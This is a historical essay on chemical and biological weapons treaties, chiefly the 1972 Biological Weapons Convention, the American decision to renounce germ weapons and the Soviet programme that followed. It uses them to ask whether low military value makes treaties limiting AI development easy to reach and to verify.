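# Why Low Perceived Military Value Does Not Make Dual-Use Technology Treaties Easy

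## What do the biological and chemical conventions ban, and why compare them with AI?

Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, which ban making, acquiring or keeping biological and chemical weapons. The BWC has no inspectors, while the CWC's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. Both conventions cover materials and equipment that factories, hospitals and laboratories use every day, which is the main reason researchers who study international limits on artificial intelligence often refer to them.

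### Dual use and verification

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. One example is a fermenter, a closed steel tank in which microbes grow in warm nutrient broth. Brewers use it to make beer. A vaccine maker can use it to grow a disease-causing bacterium, then kill the cells or extract the part that trains the immune system. A weapon maker can grow the same bacterium in the same tank and keep it alive. The two processes are much the same until the last steps, and routine cleaning between batches removes much of the evidence. A visitor who sees only the tank can tell its capacity but very little about its intended use.

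This is a problem for verification, the collection and judging of evidence on whether parties keep a treaty. Besides inspections, governments rely on satellites, informants, and declarations that other governments file about their own sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) covers five international security arrangements, and two of its cases involve a large hidden programme that informants exposed. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, then went to Iran and found it in breach of its obligations, and the agency reported the case to the UN Security Council. The BWC gave no agency the right to do the same in the Soviet Union.

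### Two kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon injures through the toxicity of a substance. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists the main families as choking agents such as chlorine, blister agents such as sulfur mustard, blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, and nerve agents such as sarin and VX. Nerve agents block an enzyme that normally clears away a signalling chemical between nerves and muscles. The muscles, including the diaphragm, then contract continuously until they fail, and a few milligrams of VX can be enough to kill.

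A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin that an organism makes. According to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), these weapons can target livestock and crops as well as people, and are easier to develop, move and hide than other weapons of mass destruction.

For a commander, chemical and biological weapons differ most in speed. Nerve agents act within minutes, but bacteria and viruses have to multiply inside the victim, so days usually pass before infected troops fall ill, and they can keep fighting until then. Wind and weather can spoil a gas attack, but the attacker soon knows whether it worked. A germ attack also depends on the weather, as well as on whether the organisms survive their release, what dose people breathe in and how fast doctors respond. If the disease is contagious,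 it may spread back to the army that released it. Persistence varies more within each kind of weapon than between them. Sarin disperses quickly, which suits an army that wants to cross the ground it has attacked, while VX lingers and can keep an enemy out of an area. Many germs die soon after release in sunlight, but anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades.

These differences explain why an officer planning next week's battle might want sarin but see little use for plague. They matter much less to someone who wants to sicken a distant city over several weeks, because delay is not a great drawback and may even help hide the attacker's identity.

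Toxins belong to both families, since living things make them but they act as chemicals. Both conventions ban them as weapons.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Diplomats faced the dual-use problem as soon as they tried to outlaw poison gas after the First World War. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) recounts how the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee in 1920 that the use of gas could be prevented only by preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition. The military officers advising the League thought that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war. They also ruled out any ban on laboratory research.

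The problem came back at each later conference. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Zanders's outline of a longer history on his blog The Trench, describes a committee at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 that judged control of production impossible because most of the toxic compounds had important industrial uses. The committee even proposed legalising gas against military targets, until the United States intervened. In 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, delegates tried to distinguish war gases from commercial chemicals so that they could restrict trade in the gases alone. They failed because the compounds were the same. Smaller states also worried that a trade ban would leave countries with a large chemical industry free to make gas, while countries without one could not buy any to retaliate with.

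The Geneva Protocol, a one-page treaty, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their development, production or stockpiling. It works as a contract among its parties, so it does not protect states that have not joined, and if one side in a war breaks it, the other may retaliate in kind. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they ratified, so for them the Protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first. Such a promise gives a state no reason to destroy its stockpile, and it leaves many states with a reason to build one for retaliation.

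The two later conventions closed that gap. Each party binds itself whatever anyone else does, and one state's violation does not release the others.

| Treaty | Dates | What it bans | Parties | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Signed 1925, in force 1928 | Use in war of chemical and bacteriological weapons, but not possession | 147 (June 2025) | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Open for signature 1972, in force 1975 | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological and toxin weapons | 189 (UN count, 2026) | None |
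| Chemical Weapons Convention | Open for signature 1993, in force 1997 | The same activities for chemical weapons, and their use | 193 | Yes, from the OPCW |

The BWC does not separately ban use. Its parties rely on the Geneva Protocol for that, although a state that keeps its promise to hold no biological weapons has none to use. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 190 BWC members, though counts vary slightly. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the BWC without ratifying it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the CWC, according to an older post on The Trench that is consistent with the OPCW's current total. Egypt and Israel are therefore not full members of either convention.

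A BWC party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the council has never opened one. Russia, which inherited the Soviet seat, is one of the five. NTI, a Washington security organisation, reports in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that states are still negotiating over compliance and verification, in talks due to feed into a 2027 review conference.

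### A ban that turns on purpose

A treaty cannot separate weapons from industrial products by listing compounds if both use the same compound. The BWC uses a different kind of rule. In Article I, the parties undertake never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic here means preventing disease. A second clause covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed for hostile use of those agents. Lawyers and diplomats use the term "general purpose criterion" for this approach of banning a substance or activity by its intended purpose instead of by a fixed list.

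In practice, the ban depends on the type and quantity of an agent. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test vaccines, but holding a tonne of dried spores would be a breach because no vaccine programme needs that much. A far smaller quantity can also indicate a breach because of its type. For example, a strain altered to resist every available antibiotic and then milled to lodge deep in the lung is hard to explain as medicine.

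Having such a powder can sometimes be explained, though. The biological convention allows work for "protective" purposes, which includes biodefence, and a defence scientist may say that nobody can test a mask or a detector without some of the powder it is meant to stop or detect. Whether a given gram is for defence or attack then depends on its makers' intentions, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them.

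Because the criterion depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, and no government can escape it by inventing an agent that the drafters did not foresee. But compliance is hard to verify, because an inspector can measure type and quantity but must infer purpose from records, staffing, location and secrecy. A list of banned agents is easy to check but also simple to get around.

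The CWC combines the two. Its definition of a chemical weapon, published by the OPCW, covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty also has schedules, which are lists of chemicals with their own reporting and inspection rules. The schedules guide inspections but do not limit the ban. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water treatment and industry depend on it, but a government that fills a bomb with chlorine has still made a chemical weapon.

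### The claim under test

A common view of arms control is that states give up weapons they do not value. Value here means perceived military value, which is how useful a state's decision-makers think a weapon would be, given the other weapons they have. For example, anthrax looks much less attractive to a government that already has hydrogen bombs than to one that does not.

The strongest form of the claim is that low military value should make a treaty easy both to reach and to keep. On this reasoning, if a country's generals see no use for a weapon, they will not lobby against a ban, and the government loses nothing by agreeing to one. It also has no motive to cheat, because cheating would bring it little. Its rivals can work this out, so they have little to fear and can do without intrusive, expensive checks.

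There is decent evidence that low perceived military value makes a weapons ban easier to sign. Delegates at Geneva in 1925 argued mostly about gas. When the Polish delegation asked them to extend the ban to bacteriological warfare, no one objected. Armies then had years of experience with gas and almost none with germs. The main example used to support the argument is Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme, which the BWC followed within three years. However, Poland had pressed for the 1925 ban because of press rumours that Soviet Russia had started a biological weapons programme, and Russia was not at the conference, so the country Poland feared was not among those that agreed so readily.

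Biological weapons are usually considered to have been less useful than chemical weapons, and the treaty banning them came quickly and without inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, then violated it with a vast secret programme. The United States and the Soviet Union both held large chemical arsenals through the 1980s, and the treaty banning chemical weapons came two decades after the biological one, with inspectors. If low military value made treaties easy to keep, the biological convention should have held up better than the chemical one.

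Low perceived military value can explain why the BWC has no inspectors, since states have little reason to police a weapon they consider worthless. It does not explain what the Soviet Union did unless Soviet leaders valued the weapon more than American leaders did. They may have, in which case the explanation would still hold for each state individually, but one state's opinion of a weapon does not show its value to the others. A government may also hedge by keeping the means to start or resume a banned activity in case others cheat or the technology changes, even if it thinks the weapon is nearly useless today.

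Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, a short appeal from an American arms control group, that chemical weapons are generally seen as having little military utility, yet have killed thousands since 1993. The Syrian government evidently did not share the general view, since it used chemical weapons after joining the CWC.

### Limits on AI development

A limit on AI development here means a cap or condition that states agree to place on training the most capable AI models. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A cap would ban training runs above some number of operations, while a condition would allow them only if, for example, the developer first passed agreed safety tests. No treaty imposes such a limit, but either kind would resemble the BWC more than the Geneva Protocol because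 it would restrict making the technology, not just using it in war.

Wasil and colleagues look to older treaties because AI is dual-use and governments have already accepted that many of its risks cross borders. More than twenty governments, including the United States and China, did so at a summit in Britain in 2023. Researchers have since proposed international bodies to set standards, monitor compliance or detect unauthorised development, and some have proposed a single joint project for the riskiest work. AI presents almost the same problem as fermenters. The chips and code that train a model to help chemists find drugs can also train one to help them find poisons, and the same model may well do both.

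Wasil and colleagues conclude from their five cases that verification is essential, citing the BWC as a warning and the OPCW as a model. But the contrast alone cannot show that inspectors made the difference, because the two conventions date from different decades and dealt with different industries, and the CWC arrived as the Cold War was ending. Wasil and colleagues also report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the BWC out of concern for proprietary information. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. It matters for AI because developers have many secrets.

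Governments think AI is useful. If states only give up what they do not value, a treaty limiting AI is close to hopeless, and effort spent designing one is mostly wasted. The main reason to doubt this is the CWC, whose members included states with large arsenals and armed forces that had wanted to keep them.

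## Did low military value produce the biological weapons ban of 1972?

Low military value did much to produce the ban, at least in Washington. In 1969 nearly all of Richard Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were of little use to the United States, and he gave them up before any treaty required it. But the advisers were judging the weapons for a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Secret American field trials had also shown that one aircraft could spread infectious bacteria over an area much larger than a city.

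### The British draft

For most of the century diplomats had treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, but in July 1968 Britain proposed to separate them. Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, told the main disarmament committee in Geneva that the 1925 Protocol needed strengthening and that governments should start with biological weapons. He said that going beyond the Protocol looked harder for chemical weapons and that international opinion about them was less clear.

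A year later, on 10 July 1969, he submitted a *Draft Convention for the Prohibition of Biological Methods of Warfare*. Its parties would have promised never to use germs in war and never to make or acquire agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification. This limit on types and quantities was an early version of the general purpose criterion. The parties would also have given up research aimed at producing such weapons, destroyed their stocks within three months and promised to negotiate on chemical weapons.

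The draft relied on complaints, with no inspectorate or routine visits. A state that believed it had been attacked with germ weapons could complain to the UN Secretary-General, and a companion resolution for the Security Council asked him to investigate such cases without delay. A state that only suspected another of making the weapons had to go to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General could investigate only if the council asked him to.

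Accounts conflict on whether the British draft of 1969 provided for on-site verification. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators later deleted Britain's provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research. They did delete the research ban, but the British text has no provision for on-site verification. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president this in a November 1969 memorandum, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified papers.

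The negotiators also dropped the Secretary-General's standing power to investigate an alleged attack, and the final convention instead sends every complaint to the Security Council. An investigation could have put UN officials on the scene, which may explain the confusion. But it would have started only after someone alleged an attack, so it would have been a poor way to find a secret weapons factory.

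### The American review

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since 1942. In *Biological warfare* (2000), a book review for the journal Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker lists what the programme had produced by the late 1960s. The army had bomblets and spray tanks for the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents meant to sicken people without killing most of them, and two toxins.

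Political trouble over chemical weapons led to the review. In March 1968 an army test of nerve gas in Utah went wrong and killed thousands of sheep. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which many governments considered a breach of the Geneva Protocol. Congressmen began to ask what the Pentagon was making and how much it spent. Wampler's (2001) guide to the documents, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, shows that Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Kissinger for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow.

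Nixon ordered the review on 28 May. He wanted to know how serious the threat was, what use the weapons had and what position to take on arms control. The review was due on 5 September, but the Pentagon delayed its contribution and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month. In the meantime, a nerve gas leak on Okinawa injured 24 Americans and revealed that the United States stored gas there. In August, Laird told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because he thought lumping the two programmes together put his department on the defensive.

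That summer the president's scientific advisers had recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare, buying no more material for it and destroying the existing stocks. In October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, reminded Kissinger of their recommendation and said he agreed with it. He also urged Nixon to publicise the decision widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical.

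The fullest case against germ weapons is in the *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a paper for a meeting on 30 October that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. Its objections to lethal germ weapons were that they were slow to take effect, unreliable and redundant.

Delay mattered because the United States had promised to use lethal germs only in retaliation. Doctors would have to recognise an outbreak as an attack, the air force would have to deliver a counterattack, and the germs would need time to make anyone ill. By then the war might be over. The weapons were unreliable because planners could not predict how many people would fall sick or confine the disease to the target area. They were redundant because in an all-out war the United States would already be using nuclear weapons against the same population. The staff concluded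 that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought incapacitating germs might help only against a poor, unprepared enemy that could not hit back.

The weapons also needed constant replacement, because the organisms die in storage. Replenishing the stock of wheat rust, a fungus for destroying crops, took 16 tons and $800,000 a year.

The staff were much more worried about germ weapons held by others. They noted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles and that almost any industrial country could make it cheaply. A secret attack could kill a large part of the American population, and the government might never identify the attacker. Since there might be nobody to retaliate against, the staff did not think an American germ arsenal would help, and they looked to public health measures and better warning devices.

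Nixon could keep a full arsenal, keep only the incapacitating weapons, continue research for both attack and defence, or limit research to defence. Only the last option was compatible with the British draft, and every agency supported it except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Within the Defense Department, Laird's civilian office and the chiefs had studied the same weapons and the same threat but reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep the stockpile.

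### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened the decisive National Security Council meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant and saying that those present knew little about it. According to the minutes in Mauroni's collection, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping the weapons.

Wheeler valued biological weapons mainly as a cheap deterrent. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and research, development and testing made up four-fifths of the programme. The stockpile amounted to pounds, not tons. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two or three years. Wheeler said that the United States could not check what its enemies had, and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. He could therefore defend the weapons as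 cheap insurance against a bad surprise without showing that they would win a battle.

DuBridge replied that the insurance might not work. The effects of an attack would take perhaps two weeks to appear, and those of retaliation another two. Nobody knew how the diseases would spread. If the country had to respond with something short of nuclear weapons, he thought gas would be better.

Laird said flatly that germ weapons did not deter. He was more concerned with chemical weapons, which he thought did deter. He warned that people who opposed germ weapons also opposed gas, and that the country was close to losing its chemical capability. He wanted the president to treat the two kinds of weapons as separate subjects, with a separate public case for each.

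Wheeler soon conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like to see a small defensive research programme. This exchange is the best direct evidence that low military value eased the decision, because the weapon's only defenders gave way within a single afternoon. *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), a thesis by a US Army officer, reports that Laird later acknowledged having had to overcome the chiefs' opposition, but that none of them fought the policy in public after Nixon announced it.

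On 25 November, Nixon renounced biological warfare, ordered plans for destroying the stocks and limited research to defence. He kept the chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation but renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. He also supported the aims of the British draft and promised to send the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had never ratified, to the Senate.

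### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Ramsden, who worked from unclassified sources, grouped the causes into public pressure, arms control and the difficulty of using the weapons. He thought the last was decisive. The minutes mostly support him, but there were at least four distinct motives, and not all of them depended on the weapons being weak.

Nixon said publicly that he was giving up germ weapons because they were unpredictable, perhaps uncontrollable, and might start global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic, and years of trials had shown that they behaved fairly predictably.

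The most impressive of these trials, code-named Shady Grove, took place over the Pacific in 1964. On 20 nights an attack aircraft released bacteria from a spray tank, and the wind carried them towards caged monkeys on five tugboats up to 100 miles away. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If it lay across the wind, it swept over about 1,900 square miles, around six times the land area of New York City. Darkness and a steady breeze over open sea are good conditions for such an attack, and a real one might have been much less effective. Still, the trials make it hard to argue that the weapon did not work.

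However, they do not refute the points about delay and redundancy. A weapon that can kill a city's people may still be of little use to a government that can destroy the city in half an hour by other means. Nixon's advisers had good grounds for saying that the United States did not need germ weapons, but much weaker grounds for telling the world that the weapons were unreliable.

**Fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb".** Tucker suggests that the public reasons were partly a message to other governments. American planners feared that poorer countries would use cheap germ weapons to offset the American nuclear arsenal, so the United States had reason to present germ weapons as not worth having. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had made the underlying argument for years. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled visiting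 Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre, in 1963. An officer there told him that the army had built its anthrax plant because spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should want strategic weapons to stay too expensive for anyone else to afford.

He later put this case to Kissinger, a friend from Harvard. It is uncertain how much it influenced Nixon. As far as the minutes show, nobody made the argument at the November meeting, and Tucker offers it as a plausible explanation but cites no document that proves it.

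The evidence that public opinion motivated Nixon is much more direct. At the meeting he called the public relations side very important and asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership" while protecting national security. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on it. According to Wampler, Nixon wanted them to understand that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved this.

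Laird wanted to give up biological weapons partly to protect chemical weapons, which the Pentagon considered more important. This had limited success. Mauroni notes that Congress and others kept grouping the two together, which made it hard to modernise the chemical stockpile.

Nixon gave up biological weapons rather than chemical ones because the armed forces would let him. Public opinion cannot explain that choice, because the dead sheep, the Okinawa leak and the dispute over Vietnam all involved chemicals. If he had only wanted to quiet his critics, he would have done better to give up chemical weapons.

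### The problem of toxins

The announcement left open what to do about toxins. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which is lethal, and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that causes severe food poisoning. The Joint Chiefs thought only the food-poisoning toxin was worth further research.

It was reasonable to treat toxins as chemicals, and both the UN Secretary-General and the World Health Organization classed them that way. But a plant that extracts toxins from bacteria looks much like one that grows bacteria for weapons, so if the United States had kept making toxins this way, outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether it had stopped making germ weapons.

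Officials told Nixon he could keep toxins, renounce them all, or renounce only those that came from living organisms and keep the right to make them synthetically. By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them all, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Kissinger recommended the compromise. Meselson thought the compromise unworkable because nobody on a battlefield could tell whether a toxin had been made by bacteria or synthesized.

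On 14 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins, regardless of how they were made. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper on toxins that covered artillery shells and absorption through the skin in detail. It also had a short section on the president's credibility, which included a question from a newspaper editorial about how Nixon could renounce one kind of poison and accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only part that mattered to the president, and that nobody much cared about toxins anyway. This account rests on one man's memory of a conversation, recalled more than fifty years after the decision. If it is right, Nixon could settle a hard question of definition quickly because little depended on the answer.

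### From the Soviet reversal to a joint text

The Soviet Union had rejected the British plan from the start. In July 1969 its delegate in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, argued that a separate treaty on biological weapons would postpone a ban on chemical weapons indefinitely and might even intensify the chemical arms race, as *Soviet Weekly* reported. Many non-aligned countries agreed with him. Even the American delegate was unsure that month whether a separate treaty was desirable. After Nixon's announcement the United States backed the British approach, but the Soviet position did not change for more than a year.

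On 30 March 1971 the Soviet delegation submitted its own draft banning only biological weapons and toxins. Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, wrote to him the same day in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva* that the draft was a substantial move towards the American view. He recalled an earlier hint from Roshchin that Moscow might move once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, and thought the Soviet government now expected ratification fairly soon. The Senate did not agree until the end of 1974, largely because of the argument over tear gas and herbicides.

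Guhin argues that Moscow changed its position because it expected something in return on chemical weapons, not because of the military value of germs. The Soviet draft also included a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

Secretary of State William Rogers recommended negotiating from the Soviet text. It lacked the British article banning use, but Rogers thought the ban on possession was enough and sought only a sentence in the preamble. But he planned to reject clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

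The United States and the Soviet Union needed only four months to agree on a draft. On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted its text, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted an identical one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Twelve delegations, including Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, sponsored the final version on 28 September, and the convention opened for signature the following April.

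### Why neither side asked for inspectors

In 1969, under Nixon, the United States had given up germ weapons for its own reasons, and it would have gone without them even if the treaty talks had failed. A government that gives up a weapon in return for a rival's promise needs to know whether the rival is keeping that promise. The United States was not making such a trade, so any Soviet promise was a gain, even one that nobody could check. Rogers and Kissinger both told Nixon that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted alone.

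In November 1969 Kissinger recommended supporting the British draft only in principle until the government had settled questions such as verification. Some officials feared that endorsing an unverifiable treaty would make it harder to insist on verification elsewhere, which mattered because nuclear arms talks were about to begin. By the spring of 1971 the government had dropped this condition. Kissinger noted in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, a memorandum to Nixon, that neither the British nor the Soviet draft had on-site verification. He wrote that inspections could work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive "to us as well as to the USSR". All the agencies considered the complaint procedure adequate because the weapons had "questionable utility".

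Low military value therefore helps explain why the treaty has no inspectors, but Kissinger gave a second reason that would also have applied to a more useful weapon. American officials did not want to open their own sites as far as effective inspections would require, an example of the transparency-security trade-off.

Kissinger also described a system of complaints as the only one the two sides could attain, which suggests that he expected Moscow to refuse anything stronger. Soviet governments had long regarded foreign inspectors as spies. Disagreement over on-site inspections had kept underground explosions out of the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963. Moscow was also hiding a biological weapons programme that dated back to 1928. But Soviet diplomats did not have to defend a refusal in 1971, because the Americans did not press them.

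### Whose judgement of value?

Low military value explains the speed of the American decision, and the decision to treat biological and chemical weapons separately, better than any other motive does. The negotiators could turn the British draft into a signed treaty in under three years because they left out chemical weapons, which the generals wanted. They promised further talks on those.

The American assessment did not carry over to other countries, though, because it relied heavily on nuclear weapons. A government without nuclear weapons has no reason to consider germ weapons redundant. Wheeler cited the low cost of germ weapons as a reason to keep a small stockpile, but that low cost would also encourage a poor country to build a large one.

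The Americans did not all agree either. Until the day of the meeting, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. In 1964 General J. H. Rothschild, who had run the army's biological programme before he retired, publicly claimed that clouds of brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Wampler thinks statements like this helped convince Soviet officials that the American programme had never really ended.

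The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, so by the American reasoning it should also have found biological weapons redundant. But around the time the negotiators finished their work, its leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological programme. The National Security Council staff had reported in 1969 that no country was known to consider biological weapons important to its security, but American intelligence knew too little to be sure of this. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to open his briefing on 18 November by admitting that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions in this field was "very limited".

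## Why did the Soviet Union expand its biological weapons program after signing?

At the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Soviet and American negotiators had settled the treaty text only months earlier, and the Soviet Union signed it the following April, so its leaders had decided to break the treaty before they joined it. The date comes from Milton Leitenberg of CISSM, who testified to the US Congress about the programme in 2014. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the programme together, relying heavily on interviews with former weapons scientists because the Russian government keeps the archives closed.

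A country can hedge modestly by keeping a vaccine laboratory whose staff could switch to weapons work if a rival cheated. The Soviet Union hedged on an industrial scale. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight standby plants intended for a major war with the United States. Together, they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The country also held stockpiles, so its program went beyond hedging.

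### Biopreparat

Most of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, which the government created by a top-secret edict in 1971. It was officially a civilian enterprise, which was believable in a country with a large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes. But it reported to the 15th Directorate, the small office of the General Staff (the high command of the armed forces) that ran the biological programme. According to lecture slides from CISSM, about 15 per cent of Biopreparat's work really was civilian, enough to give local people an explanation.

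Officials called these cover stories "legends", and each institute had two. The first was that it did civilian research. The second, for staff who needed to know more, was that it worked on defence against germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance officially learned that the work was for attack. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 people out of 4,200 had that clearance. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought any adult would have guessed the real purpose.

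Estimates of the programme's size vary with what people count. Leitenberg's testimony gives 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. His slides list about 45 for Biopreparat alone, including production units and standby plants, and about eight more for the agriculture ministry. Nobody has published a reliable staff total. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), a report on the two men's history of the programme, says only that it employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

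Counts of the agents range from 12 to 15. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, told Mikhail Gorbachev that the Defence Ministry had 12 by 1985. Leitenberg says that 13 had passed tests by 1990. Zilinskas lists 15, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. Four of the 15 attack livestock.

The new programme was distinctive because it tried to improve on natural pathogens. Scientists bred or engineered anthrax and plague bacteria that could survive several antibiotics. They altered plague so that standard tests would miss it until the disease was advanced. In a project code-named Hunter, they tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that an antibiotic given to kill the bacterium would release the virus.

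None of the engineered strains reached the stockpile, which still held only older strains in 1990. Delivery systems also lagged behind the research. The air force had spray tanks for about 20 medium-range bombers, each able to contaminate 1,000 to 4,000 square kilometres, and cluster bombs that scattered 108 bomblets. The designers copied the bomblet almost directly from American designs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. None of these aircraft could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile, although other writers have reported one.

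### Who wanted the weapons

In the late 1960s the programme was in trouble. Soviet biology had not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. The older method, exposing microbes to chemicals or radiation and breeding from the deadliest survivors, was yielding little. Domaradskij claimed the military command considered closing the programme. Many senior officers thought the growing nuclear arsenal made germ weapons unnecessary, as did Nixon's advisers.

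Scientists changed the government's mind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties who was rising fast in the party, advised both the Politburo and the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. In 1970 or 1971 he wrote to the Central Committee, together with three colleagues according to the CISSM slides, proposing to use the new molecular biology to make better weapons. Nobody outside Russia has seen the letter. One account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a former institute director, who had not read it but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

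Several scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas said that Ovchinnikov did not care about germ weapons but wanted money for a field in which Soviet science was far behind. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon.

His ally in the armed forces was Yefim Smirnov, a general and military doctor who had run the biological programme since the 1950s and needed an argument against the officers who wanted to end it. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry. Zilinskas thinks opposition within the General Staff had probably ended by the time of the decision. The CISSM slides suggest instead that the ministry was unenthusiastic and carried on partly with its older methods. Both accounts describe the Military-Industrial Commission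 as essential to keeping the programme alive afterwards.

The plans for using the weapons are even harder to establish. None of the interviewed scientists had clearance to see war plans, and they relied on what military colleagues had told them. Several uses came up:

- After an all-out nuclear exchange, plague or smallpox would kill Americans who had survived, so that the Soviet Union could recover faster than its enemy.
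- In a war with limited use of nuclear weapons, incapacitating germs would sicken the defenders of ports and airfields and leave the facilities intact for Soviet troops.
- In a war with China, germs would offset the size of the Chinese population. A large share of the scientists named China as the target.

The Soviet bombers could not reach American cities, and Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been in Europe or China. The weapons may also have been meant for sabotage, which would not have needed bombers. A former Biopreparat director told The Spectator (1993) that the organisation's council had discussed having special forces or terrorists release plague in undeclared wars. The CISSM slides raise a less sinister possibility, that the weapons makers were out of control and built huge research and production capacity without a clear purpose. That would fit a programme that began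 as a bid for research money.

### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Soviet officials justified the programme internally by claiming that the United States had never stopped its own. All the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard this at briefings from KGB officers, who offered no proof. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American weapons laboratories, which the US government was turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

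Some of this distrust was probably sincere. Soviet officials tended to assume that nothing appeared in an official American journal without government approval, as in the Soviet Union. When a US Army journal published a 1970 article on hypothetical "ethnic weapons", they may well have read it as an announcement. Smirnov could argue that Washington had closed its laboratories for show and moved the work to companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength, and the generals used the inflated figures to get money from the Politburo.

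But the most senior intelligence officers would have seen the raw reports, and Soviet agents never found a site that could have housed the alleged American programme. Petrovsky's visit came after the decision, so his scepticism cannot have caused it.

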